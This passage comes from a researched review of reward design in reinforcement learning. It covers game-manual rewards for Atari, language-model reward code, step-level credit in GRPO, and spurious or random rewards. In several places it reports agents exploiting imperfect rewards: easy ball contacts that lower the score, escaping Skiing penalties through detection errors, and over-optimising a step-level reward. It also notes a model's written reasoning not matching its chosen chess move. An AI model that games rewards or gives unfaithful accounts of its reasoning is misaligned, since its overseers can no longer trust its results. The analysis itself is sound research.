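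This gives a coarse description of a game. The question about ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man has a single answer, but a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for extra points, so a fixed penalty for touching them is sometimes wrong. The program also ignores contacts that don't involve the player. In Breakout, it can therefore reward the agent when the paddle touches the ball, but not when the ball breaks a brick, which scores points. The contact reward is not potential-based, so its form doesn't prevent the agent from pursuing easy hits even when this lowers its score, as the 2018 agent trained on human preferences sometimes did.

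### Results with a delayed score

Wu and colleagues wanted to imitate tasks where feedback comes only at the end, such as a robot that either manages to pour coffee or fails, so they changed Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout to give the whole score when the game ends. The table shows the final game score without the manual and then with it. R2D1 is a single-machine version of R2D2.

| Algorithm | Tennis | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout |
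|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | −23 → −5 | 452 → 580 | 2 → 14 |
| PPO | −23 → −6 | 204 → 253 | 2 → 9 |
| R2D1 | −23 → −1 | 2,116 → 3,115 | 2 → 10 |
| Agent57 | −23 → 0 | 708 → 1,000 | 2 → 38 |

The manual helped every algorithm in every game, and a short description from Wikipedia gave the same 12 scores as the official manual. The text affects training only through a "yes" or "no" for each object, so the two sources probably produced the same answers. In Breakout, the manual may have added only the information that hitting the ball is good.

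A second table in the paper gives averages over three runs for every algorithm except Agent57. R2D1 shows a clear gain in Ms. Pac-Man, with 3,001 points against 1,999 and spreads of about 200 and 110. A2C's gain in the same game is much less certain, with 455 points against 387 and spreads of more than 60. The table lists −4.5 for A2C with the manual in Breakout, which must be an error because Breakout never takes points away. The first table lists 14 for the same combination, so the intended figure may have been 14.5.

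The scores are also low in absolute terms. The best Breakout result is 38, whereas DQfD reached 310 with the ordinary game score and expert recordings. In Tennis, Agent57's score of 0 could mean that the two players won the same number of points, or that the agent learned to return the ball without winning points, like the Pong agent whose volleys never ended.

### What the delay does to the baseline

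With a discount factor, the delay can change which behaviour is best, although Wu and colleagues state that it does not change the optimisation problem. Their claim holds for the undiscounted score. If γ is 0.99, a Breakout game that ends after 200 steps with 2 points is worth 2 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27 at the start, while one that ends after 1,000 steps with 14 points is worth 14 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0006. An agent that maximised the discounted return would therefore lose quickly. In Tennis, where the baseline's total is negative, the same discount favours long matches.

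Reward clipping may have weakened the delayed score further. Many Atari algorithms limit each reward to a size of 1, so according to the paper, any auxiliary reward between 2 and 50 should work as well as 5. If the same limit applied to the delayed score, a final score of 14 counted for no more than a final score of 2 or a single touch of the ball.

So the baseline had very little to learn from, and almost any reward for touching the ball might have helped. A fairer test would compare the manual-based reward with another reward given equally often.

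The agents with the manual also had help that the baselines lacked. In the three games with delayed scores, their auxiliary reward used object positions from the emulator's memory as well as information from the manual. Wu and colleagues labelled the positions of objects in about 15 frames and fitted a formula that recovers those positions from the memory, instead of detecting objects on the screen.

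With ordinary scoring, the manual did not improve the final score, but Wu and colleagues report that it made training faster. In their table, Agent57 with the manual matched its baseline performance at one million steps after 600,000 steps in Tennis, 510,000 in Ms. Pac-Man and 8,911 in Breakout, where the speed-up was 112-fold. They present these figures as results with ordinary scoring in the text, but with delayed scoring in the table's caption.

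The table's figures do not show whether it used the delayed or the ordinary score. With a delayed score, the Breakout baseline reached only 2 points, so matching it within 8,911 steps would be easy and the 112-fold speed-up would mean little. The Tennis figure fits the ordinary score better, since an agent should not need 600,000 steps to match a baseline that had learned almost nothing. Until this is resolved, the table is weak evidence that a manual speeds up learning when points are already frequent.

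### Skiing from the screen alone

Skiing already delays its penalties for missed gates, so it needed no change. It was also the only game in which Wu and colleagues ran the whole method using screen images as input. A neural network called SPACE detected the objects, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labeled them. CLIP's labels changed from frame to frame, so a tracking program followed each object and kept its most frequent label.

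An A2C agent with this reward beat both plain A2C and MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model of the game. It scored 60 per cent better than random play, but a gap of 50 per cent to Agent57 remained. The paper's introduction gives the reduction in frames compared with the best agent as 1,000-fold, but its results section gives it as more than 10-fold. According to the paper, Agent57 needs 80 billion frames, so the first figure implies about 80 million frames and the second fewer than 8 billion. Tuning the discount factor had already greatly reduced the number of frames needed for Skiing without a manual.

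Detection errors also made the Skiing reward unreliable. When the skier touched a tree, SPACE could merge the two into one object, and the agent escaped the penalty. SPACE could also miss a flag beside the skier, so the agent did not receive the reward it should have. Even with perfect detection, the reward would not fully match the aim of the game, because a skier can touch a flag from outside the gate. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a collection of modified Atari games, includes a reward for passing between the poles, which fits the aim more closely.

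### Correlation with the game score

Wu and colleagues cite the auxiliary reward's strong positive correlation with the game score during training as evidence that the reward was good. The correlation does rule out the failure that Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models, where the learned reward rose while the score collapsed.

But two quantities can rise together because the agent is improving. An agent that gets better at Breakout keeps the ball in play longer, so it touches the ball more often and breaks more bricks. The number of seconds played would also rise, even though a reward for each second would not depend on how many bricks the agent breaks.

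The correlation between game score and auxiliary reward can be misleading. Suppose that at five points in training the score is 2, 3, 7, 8 and 12, and the auxiliary reward is 10, 14, 15, 19 and 20. Their correlation is 0.92. But between points, the score rises by 1, 4, 1 and 4, while the auxiliary reward rises by 4, 1, 4 and 1. The correlation between these changes is −1, because the auxiliary reward grew most when the score grew least.

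*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of correlation. It builds rewards for simulated robots from small pieces of code written by a language model. It weights each piece partly by the language model's own judgement and partly by how closely the piece's reward follows the agent's performance during training, allowing for delayed effects. To measure how closely they match, it combines the correlation between the reward and performance curves with the correlation between their changes.

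Comparing changes removes a steady upward trend, but not every effect of improvement. If the Breakout agent suddenly learns to return the ball, touches and points jump together. Comparing many games played by one fixed version of the agent would avoid this problem by keeping its skill constant. But that comparison could not show how much contact reward the agent would get for behaviour it avoids, such as bouncing the ball forever off a wall with no bricks left.

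### Language models that score play or write reward code

More recent methods use general-purpose language models, which can analyze both game manuals and the agent's play. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Yan and Yang (2025) started with a PPO agent that played Pong imperfectly. They converted its games into text and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the most important moments. GPT-4o then suggested better actions for those moments and assigned a reward or penalty for what the agent did. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, plain PPO averaged 0.3. Adding the suggested actions raised the average to 0.4, adding the rewards raised it to 0.5, and adding both raised it to 0.8.

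Tan and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o's rewards with RND's novelty bonus but kept the same important moments. That agent averaged 0.35, as did one with the learned auxiliary reward of Zheng, Oh and Singh. So the content of GPT-4o's rewards seems to have mattered, not only their frequency. The evidence is thin, because the results had spreads of 0.1 to 0.2. The paper's only evidence on the quality of the rewards themselves is a case study of three moments from one episode.

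A language model can also score every step. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it receives a description of the current state and returns a reward. The agent multiplies this reward by a weight and adds it to the environment reward and a separate exploration bonus. Training therefore requires querying the language model at every step.

Reward code takes less compute to use, because the language model writes it before training starts. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to divide a robot task into subtasks and write a function that measures progress through them. They used this function as a potential, like the match with the instructions in Montezuma's Revenge. In two difficult tasks, their agents succeeded almost every time, while agents trained with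 the comparison methods succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time.

Other systems generate many rewards and keep the one that works best. Eureka, a system from Nvidia, uses a language model to write 16 reward functions in each of five rounds. It trains an agent on each function, scores the agents with a separate measure of success, and gives the results to the language model for the next round. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) built a related system in which language models also write the measure of success. They found that the average candidate fails, so a user has to run the search several times to find a good one. Liu and colleagues address this instability by keeping successful pieces of code from one round to the next. On 17 robot tasks, their method beat earlier methods by 25.2 per cent in locomotion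 and 6.6 per cent in manipulation.

Such a search is a practical version of the optimal-reward problem of Singh and colleagues, so the reward function it selects need not accurately represent the goal.

### Gains without a language-based reward

A language model can also improve an agent without supplying any reward. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) uses one to guide exploration in existing algorithms. With DQN, it raised the score in 13 of 15 Atari games. The average score in Freeway rose from 5.3 to 20.6, but the score in Breakout barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.74. *TextAtari* (2025) has the language model play the games itself, with a summary of the manual, at most 300 tokens long, in its prompt.

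In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a fixed auxiliary reward for completing a skill in Montezuma's Revenge. The language model has no part in setting this reward and only labels the skills so that the agent can find and reuse them.

Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to suggest actions in a grid game with a key and a locked door. The agent relies less on the suggestions when the model is uncertain. In the smaller version of the game, the agent succeeded in 99.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 5.9 per cent for PPO alone, though with only one random seed. The model's suggestions matched an optimal planner's choice in 99.17 per cent of states. Most studies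 that use language models to supply rewards give no comparable accuracy figure for those rewards.

### Checking a generated reward against the game

Radji, Michel and Piteau (2025) did make such a check in *Octax*, a fast collection of 21 simple arcade games in CHIP-8, a format from the 1970s. For each game, they had written one function that calculates the score and another that detects the end of the game. Both functions use the registers, 16 small memory cells where the game keeps its data. The researchers then gave GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, each game's raw code and asked it to write the same two functions.

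GPT-4o mini reproduced the score function exactly in 12 of the 21 games, mostly those where a single register counted points. It reproduced the function for the end of the game in only 4, often because it missed that a game could end in more than one way. In Pong, one register holds both players' points, and the correct score function subtracts the opponent's points from the agent's. The model instead returned the raw register, which rises when either player scores, so an agent rewarded for increases in that number would get some reward for losing a point.

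Radji and colleagues point out that their test compares code, so it may reject a function that uses different registers but would still work as a reward. Newer models would probably do better. Even a perfect result would be of limited use to a slow learner, because an exact copy of a game's score is as sparse as the original.

The game score can also be the wrong standard for judging a reward taken from a manual. In Kangaroo, the player's goal according to the manual is to rescue a young kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points. A reward that follows the manual could therefore match the designers' intention better and still lower the score. In Seaquest, Delfosse and colleagues asked a language model for a reward that favours rescuing divers over shooting enemies. PPO agents learned from this reward, but the game score is not a fair measure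 of their performance.

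## Learning speed, final performance and the cost of dense rewards

Researchers who report that a dense reward helps may mean that the agent learns faster, performs better at the end of training, or reaches a given level of performance with fewer resources. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. For example, with ordinary scoring, the Atari manuals reportedly sped up training but did not improve the final scores.

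### Learning curves that cross

Suppose one agent trains with a dense reward and another with a sparse one. The first quickly approaches a ceiling of 80 points, and the second slowly approaches 100. If t is the number of training steps in millions, their scores might follow these curves:

dense: 80 · (1 − exp(−t/10))

sparse: 100 · (1 − exp(−t/40))

| Training steps (millions) | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
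|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 22 |
| 20 | 69 | 39 |
| 50 | 79 | 71 |
| 64 | 80 | 80 |
| 160 | 80 | 98 |

The dense reward is far better at 20 million steps but clearly worse at 160 million, so an experiment's conclusion depends on when it stops. The lower final performance could come from a bonus that never fades, like the novelty bonus that made an agent avoid the coin it was supposed to collect.

Comparing the rewards at equal computing can reverse the result again. Suppose each step with the dense reward takes five times as much computing, perhaps because a large model has to score it. The computing needed for 50 million steps with the sparse reward is then enough for only 10 million with the dense one. In that comparison the sparse reward leads by 71 to 51, although it trails by 71 to 79 when both are trained for 50 million steps.

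### What a short Atari benchmark measures

Many recent studies deliberately keep training short. The Atari 100K benchmark allows an agent 100,000 interactions with each game, whereas the classic agents trained for 200 million frames. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) tested whether agents rank the same at both budgets. The agents differed in their learning algorithms, not their rewards, but the same question about when to stop training applies to comparisons of rewards.

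One of them, the dueling network of 2016, estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. Three others, C51, QR-DQN and IQN, estimate the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average. Distributional agents did best with 200 million frames, so later researchers took them as the standard to beat at 100,000 interactions. With that many interactions, however, the dueling network had a median score of 0.23, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. C51 reached 0.09, QR-DQN 0.08 and IQN 0.05. On the mean, C51 was slightly ahead of the dueling network, by 0.31 to 0.29.

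The size of the gain from DrQ, a method that adds image augmentation to the dueling network, depended on the baseline. It was reported as 82 per cent over a distributional agent, but Korkmaz puts it at 11 per cent over the plain dueling network, and a later re-implementation of DrQ did worse than the dueling network. Korkmaz also criticises the selection of games, because the benchmark's creators chose those in which their own method or a distributional agent did well.

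A theoretical result explains how such reversals can happen. Suppose an agent estimates action values as weighted sums of d features, and an error I remains however much data it collects. On the hardest tasks of this kind, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee over K episodes grows roughly as

d · √K + √d · I · K

The first term is the loss from learning the weights, and the second is the loss from the remaining error. For example, a simple agent might have d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a richer one d = 40 and I = 0.01. After 2,000 episodes, the formula gives a loss of about 1,080 for the simple agent and 1,915 for the richer one. After 100,000 episodes, it gives about 34,800 and 19,000. The curves cross near 14,000 episodes, so a benchmark that ends earlier favours the simple agent.

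If an agent trained with a dense reward outscores the baseline after 100,000 interactions, the dense reward has sped up early learning. Testing whether it also improves final performance requires a longer run.

### A slower route to the same level

In one laboratory task, the sparse reward caught up. Physicists often have to turn a crystal until one of its axes lines up with an X-ray beam, which they judge from the pattern of spots that the crystal produces. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to do this from the patterns alone. At step t the agent received

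100 · (previous angle to the target − new angle) / (starting angle · √t)

It also received 100 points for coming within five degrees of the target in at most 50 steps. If it started 60 degrees away, a first turn that brought it 10 degrees closer earned 16.7 points.

This reward is not potential-based. The agent loses only 11.8 points by turning back on the second step, so going back and forth earns it a small net reward. Because of the divisor √t, an agent that did this forever would collect about 10 points in total, far less than the 100 for finishing.

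For comparison, Oppliger and colleagues gave an agent a reward of −1 at every step and 100 at the target. The penalty is the same whichever way the agent turns, so it gives no guidance on direction. The agent learned more slowly than with the dense reward but performed equally well by the end of training.

### When every attempt fails

A sparse reward can also fail to produce any progress, and the usual training method for language models makes it easy to see why. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of completions for the same prompt. A verifier gives each completion a reward R of 1 or 0, and the completion's advantage is

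A = (R − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If two of eight completions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct completion has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When each of G completions succeeds with probability p, the chance of a useful group is

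1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

For G = 8 this is 99 per cent at p = 0.5, 57 per cent at p = 0.1 and 8 per cent at p = 0.01.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of GRPO to a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. Before this training, the model solved 66.1 per cent of mazes, 2.4 per cent of FlowFree puzzles (joining pairs of coloured dots without crossing lines) and 2.9 per cent of Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes onto targets). After 1,000 training steps with a reward for complete success only, it solved 72.9 per cent of mazes but only 2.5 per cent of FlowFree puzzles. Zhu and colleagues report that the sparse reward gave little useful signal on Sokoban too, but they give no figures for this.

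The dense reward gave partial credit. In FlowFree, for example, 35 per cent of the reward was for leaving the given dots in place and 30 per cent was for keeping each colour connected. With dense rewards, the model solved 7.9 per cent of FlowFree puzzles and 6.1 per cent of Sokoban puzzles. On mazes it reached 72.2 per cent, which is not measurably different from the sparse result in a test of 1,000 mazes.

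Each group had 16 videos. If all FlowFree puzzles had been equally hard, about a third of the groups would have contained a success, so the formula alone doesn't explain the complete lack of progress. If the successes had been concentrated in a few easy puzzles, fewer groups would have been useful.

A dense reward can get training started but still leave the model far from good performance. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models to find the best move in chess puzzles. The sparse reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was the probability of winning after the chosen move, estimated by a separate network that solves 95.4 per cent of such puzzles. If a model tries eight different suboptimal moves, they all get a sparse reward of 0, but the dense reward still ranks them.

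The sparse reward failed completely on two of the three models, and the dense reward generally did better. Yet every model levelled off at 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles solved, compared with 66.5 per cent for chess programs that play at about the level of a strong club player. Hwang and colleagues traced this to the models' lack of chess knowledge. When given a position and up to five legal moves, none of the original models could ever write down the resulting position. Training on 1,000 worked explanations from OpenAI's o3 did not raise the plateau.

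Later work supports that diagnosis and shows that the plateau could be overcome. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) first trained a model to predict the best move directly, which made the subsequent reinforcement learning effective. Their 7-billion-parameter models surpassed the leading open-source reasoning models at chess, but the written reasoning often did not match the chosen move. Training on sequences of several moves avoided this mismatch and produced similar playing strength.

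### The price of crediting each step

The dense rewards for puzzles and chess moves grade a whole attempt. They give the model something to learn from when no attempt succeeds, but GRPO still applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If a solution sets up a problem correctly and makes an error in the last line, training discourages the good steps along with the bad one. A step-level reward is meant to distinguish the good steps from the bad one.

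Vikash Singh, Weicong Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured how much computation this separation requires. Their main step-level reward is a *Monte-Carlo reward*, which uses repeated sampling to estimate how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct answer. They cut each completion into six segments and had the model finish the solution four times from each of the five cuts. The share of correct endings estimates the value at that point, and each segment's credit is the change in value from its start to its end. If one in four continuations succeeds before a segment and three in four after it, the segment earns 0.5. If an error in the next segment then makes all four continuations fail, that segment earns −0.75. Because adding a segment to a text has only one possible result, this change in value estimates the segment's advantage.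 Training adds this estimate to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

The Monte-Carlo version of GRPO generates 20 continuations for each completion and never trains the model on them. If the cuts are evenly spaced and each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, the continuations average half the length of a completion. Together they then use ten times as many tokens as the completion, or 91 per cent of the total, which is the share that Singh and colleagues measured. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO updated the model 584 times and the Monte-Carlo version updated it 50 times.

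The full project consisted of 1,668 training runs on six small models from the Qwen and Llama families, including runs that tested other ways to use the compute. Singh and colleagues recorded their hypotheses and main comparisons in internal files before each study. The main tests of dense rewards used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

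The model trained with the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points less accurate after the same number of tokens. A repeat with twelve new random seeds gave a deficit of 14.9 points.

Counting tokens somewhat overstates the computing time the Monte-Carlo reward needs, because a computer can generate many continuations at once and does not have to train on them. With the full token budget, a run on one processor took 0.14 hours with the Monte-Carlo reward and 0.43 hours with plain GRPO. Even when Singh and colleagues stopped plain GRPO at 0.14 hours, it was ahead by 7.8 points and led with all twelve seeds.

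They also tried step-level rewards that take less compute. One used fewer continuations per cut. Another replaced the continuations with a *critic*, a simple statistical model that predicts the value of a partial solution from the language model's internal activity. The table gives the difference in accuracy from plain GRPO, in percentage points.

| Step-level reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
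|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, credit for change in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, final reward minus predicted value | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The critic used no extra tokens, but fitting it increased training time by almost a quarter, which cancelled its small gain.

Some of these comparisons stop after very little training, which could understate the value of a reward whose benefits appear later. In a further study with longer completions, Singh and colleagues gave four step-level methods as much time as plain GRPO needed to use its whole token budget. The Monte-Carlo version with four continuations still trailed plain GRPO by 3.3 points. The version with one continuation trailed by 1.1 points, with an uncertainty range from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead, so a single-continuation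 reward may work about as well as no step-level reward in that setting.

The large deficit at equal tokens is partly due to the 380-token limit on completions. At first, 73 per cent of completions reached the limit, so some of what the models learned was to finish within it. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit fell to 6.6 points. These comparisons also covered only models with up to 4 billion parameters. In a separate set of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no version of the dense reward beat plain GRPO's average gain. The methods were adaptations of published ones. The original VinePPO, for instance, samples nine continuations at every reasoning step, and its developers reported that it beat GRPO.

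### Why good directions gave no better training

The Monte-Carlo credits contained information about which steps helped. Singh and colleagues isolated the part of each update that GRPO could not have produced by reweighting whole completions, then compared its direction with a separate estimate of the direction in which accuracy rises fastest. The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84. It fell to about zero when they shuffled the credits within each completion.

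A separate study used a learning rate ten times higher and trained with these credits for 32 updates. The results were within 3 points of plain GRPO when the credits had a low weight, but 12.4 points worse when they had a high weight. During the high-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent while the cosine stayed above 0.96.

A cosine measures the direction of an update but not its length. To maximise −x² from x = 1, the right direction is towards zero, but a step of length 3 in that direction ends at x = −2, where the value is −4 instead of −1. By a standard measure of the difference between two policies, the high-weight runs had moved the model about 30 times as far from its starting point as the low-weight runs. The model's choice of tokens had also become much more random. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training had over-optimised the step-level reward.

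A second test accounts for how noisy each update is. By this measure, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as plain GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token, because each update used roughly eleven times as many tokens. The per-token test correctly predicted the order of the versions with one, two and four continuations. However, it overestimated the accuracy of every reward by 0.8 to 1.8 points, which is as large as the gains researchers hope to detect with it.

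Singh and colleagues had more success with choosing better problems. They used a quick prediction to pick problems that the model would solve about half the time, because a group of answers to such a problem is most likely to include both right and wrong ones. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another for the same number of tokens, but mostly by speeding up learning rather than improving final performance. When they trained the first model for twice as long, the lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, and plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate did almost as well.

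### How often the starting model succeeds

The strongest results for dense rewards come from models that rarely succeed at first. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied this starting success rate in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. One task was a single competition problem, which asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). One factor gives 51 pairs and the other 67, and they share the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The sparse reward was given only for the correct answer. For the dense reward, a language model checked the solution for five intermediate results like these and gave more credit for later ones.

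| Starting model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained beforehand on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained beforehand to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dense reward made a very large difference at 3.9 per cent and almost none at 26.6. Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the original model hardly ever produces, against the common view that it only makes existing behaviour more frequent. The last row limits that conclusion, because those models learned to reach some intermediate results (their average dense reward rose to about 0.6) but never gave the right answer. The conclusion is also limited because the experiment trained and tested the model on a single problem, with a reward made specially for it.

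A second task, reproducing a film quotation word for word, gave a similar result. A model that initially produced the quotation in 0.5 per cent of attempts reached 10 per cent after training with the sparse reward and nearly 50 per cent with a dense reward based on *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the text. But when the starting model already produced the quotation fairly often, the dense reward gave a lower final success rate than the sparse one. Clay and colleagues suggest that the edit-distance reward for an exact match is too little above that for a near miss.

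In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search the web and use tools, adding a learned score for the quality of the whole attempt to the reward for a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 61.6 to 72.8 per cent on Bamboogle, which requires combining several facts, and from 32 to 41 per cent on xbench, a test of deep search. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, it rose only from 34.0 to 36.9 per cent, and it fell on the questions of middle difficulty. The added score made no useful difference on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where the original model already scored 94.6 per cent. In the two tests where they varied the weight on the learned score, setting it too high lowered performance.

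These gains don't account for the compute needed to run the reward model, which has 8 billion parameters and writes an analysis of each attempt before scoring it. Calculating an edit distance takes almost no compute. In robotics, a Monte-Carlo reward may be impossible to obtain because, as *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out, nobody can return a real robot to the same intermediate state at will to try many continuations.

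In most of these cases, whether a dense reward is useful thus depends on the model's starting success rate. If the model succeeds often enough for groups to contain both right and wrong answers, a sparse reward usually suffices, and a resource-intensive dense reward has to improve training enough to justify the extra resources. If success is rare, partial credit can provide the first usable signal.

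The results in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) fit this pattern less neatly. Palandye, Glick and Kaul trained a small model that already solved 33.1 per cent of GSM8K problems. It reached 53.8 per cent with a reward for the final answer alone and 63.7 per cent with a reward for the steps alone. A mixture with 10 per cent of the weight on the steps gave 49.3 per cent, less than the final-answer reward alone, so the benefit did not grow steadily with the weight. These figures are not for equal amounts of compute, which matters because the Monte-Carlo reward lost its lead only when Singh and colleagues counted the compute it used.

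## What a higher score shows about the reward model

When an agent scores higher after training with a reward model, it is tempting to conclude that the model captures the task. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The agent trained with the reward model earns a higher true reward.
2. The gain comes from the content of the model's rewards, not from their frequency or size, from extra information, or from a weak baseline.
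3. Rewards help an agent learn because they agree with the true reward.
4. The agreement extends to behaviour that this agent never showed.

If all four hold, the reward model is faithful. An experimenter can establish the first by training enough agents and scoring them properly. The other three need separate evidence, because a higher score is possible when any of them is false.

### Gains without information about the task

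A novelty bonus raises the score in Montezuma's Revenge although it contains no information about keys, doors or points. A language model trained with a coin toss as its reward is an even clearer case. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which it solved 49.4 per cent before training.

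| An answer earns a reward of 1 if it | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| is correct | 29.1 |
| matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

An experimenter who tried only the first reward would probably attribute the whole gain to accurate grading. If the effects are additive, accurate grading accounts for 7.7 of the 29.1 points, and the coin-toss reward accounts for the rest. On most Llama and OLMo models, however, rewards unrelated to correctness gave little improvement or made performance worse.

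Researchers disagree about why random rewards raise the score. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often writes Python code while it reasons, although it cannot run the code. It did so in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in about 90 per cent afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 per cent. If those two accuracy rates had stayed the same, the increase in code use would have added only about 8 points, so it explains less than half of the gain from random rewards.

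The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how a random reward could strengthen such habits. GRPO limits, or clips, the proportion by which one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random updates might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They find that clipping makes a model's answers more uniform but gives it no useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models.

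*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen test problems in its training data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes them to the prompt. Its experiments gave random rewards to an OLMo model prompted with meaningless strings of tokens, and the outcome changed sharply when a mathematics instruction accompanied the strings. Oertell and co-workers found no consistent gain from random rewards. Whichever explanation is right, random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any gain must come from something other than such information.

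The baseline may also be too low. According to the project page *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant passage in the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a good prompt, since prompting requires no training. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), a language model receives rewards as messages in its prompt. False messages produced lower accuracy than true ones, but higher accuracy than the plain baseline.

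Agents that learn from recorded behaviour can also do well with the wrong reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 such agents, many of them with the true reward replaced by zero everywhere, by random numbers, or by the true reward multiplied by −1. On several sets of recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on these wrong rewards moved better than the robot in the recordings, and a few beat agents trained on the true reward.

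The learning algorithm and the recordings together explain this. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that could lead to situations missing from the data. The Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so an agent has to keep hopping to stay in familiar situations. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, every recording lasts 1,000 steps. This advantage disappears, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that imitated the recordings.

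Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control. They also propose a measure of how much the recordings help:

best possible return / (best possible return − worst return from the three wrong rewards)

If the best possible return is 100 and the worst wrong reward still gives a return of 80, the measure is 5. If the worst wrong reward gives 0, the measure is 1. Yang and colleagues trained offline Atari agents on human preferences, and those agents also learned cautiously from recorded play. The same control would therefore help separate the effect of the preferences from that of the recordings.

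### Rewards that help without agreeing

Even when a reward's content explains the gain, that content may not match the true reward. In the five-state corridor, the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. Suppose the agent instead gets 0.25 for each step right and −0.25 for each step left. This progress signal differs from the true reward at every step. It is too low on the step that reaches the goal, too high on earlier steps right, and negative on steps left, where the true reward is 0. But with γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal is still the best policy, and an untrained agent learns it sooner because every step gives feedback.

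*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that countless reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. One could therefore weaken the premise to require agreement only about which behaviour is best. The earlier corridor bonus of 0.3 for every step to the right doesn't meet even this weaker requirement, yet it helped the short-sighted agent.

The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how closely two rewards agree. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. Lv and co-workers found that correct grading raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 from 4.8 to 75.9 per cent. When they reversed the grades on 40 per cent of the training questions, the model still reached 72.0 per cent, which is 95 per cent of the original gain. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent. The reward with more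 errors thus produced the better training result, because the two models tolerated different amounts of error.

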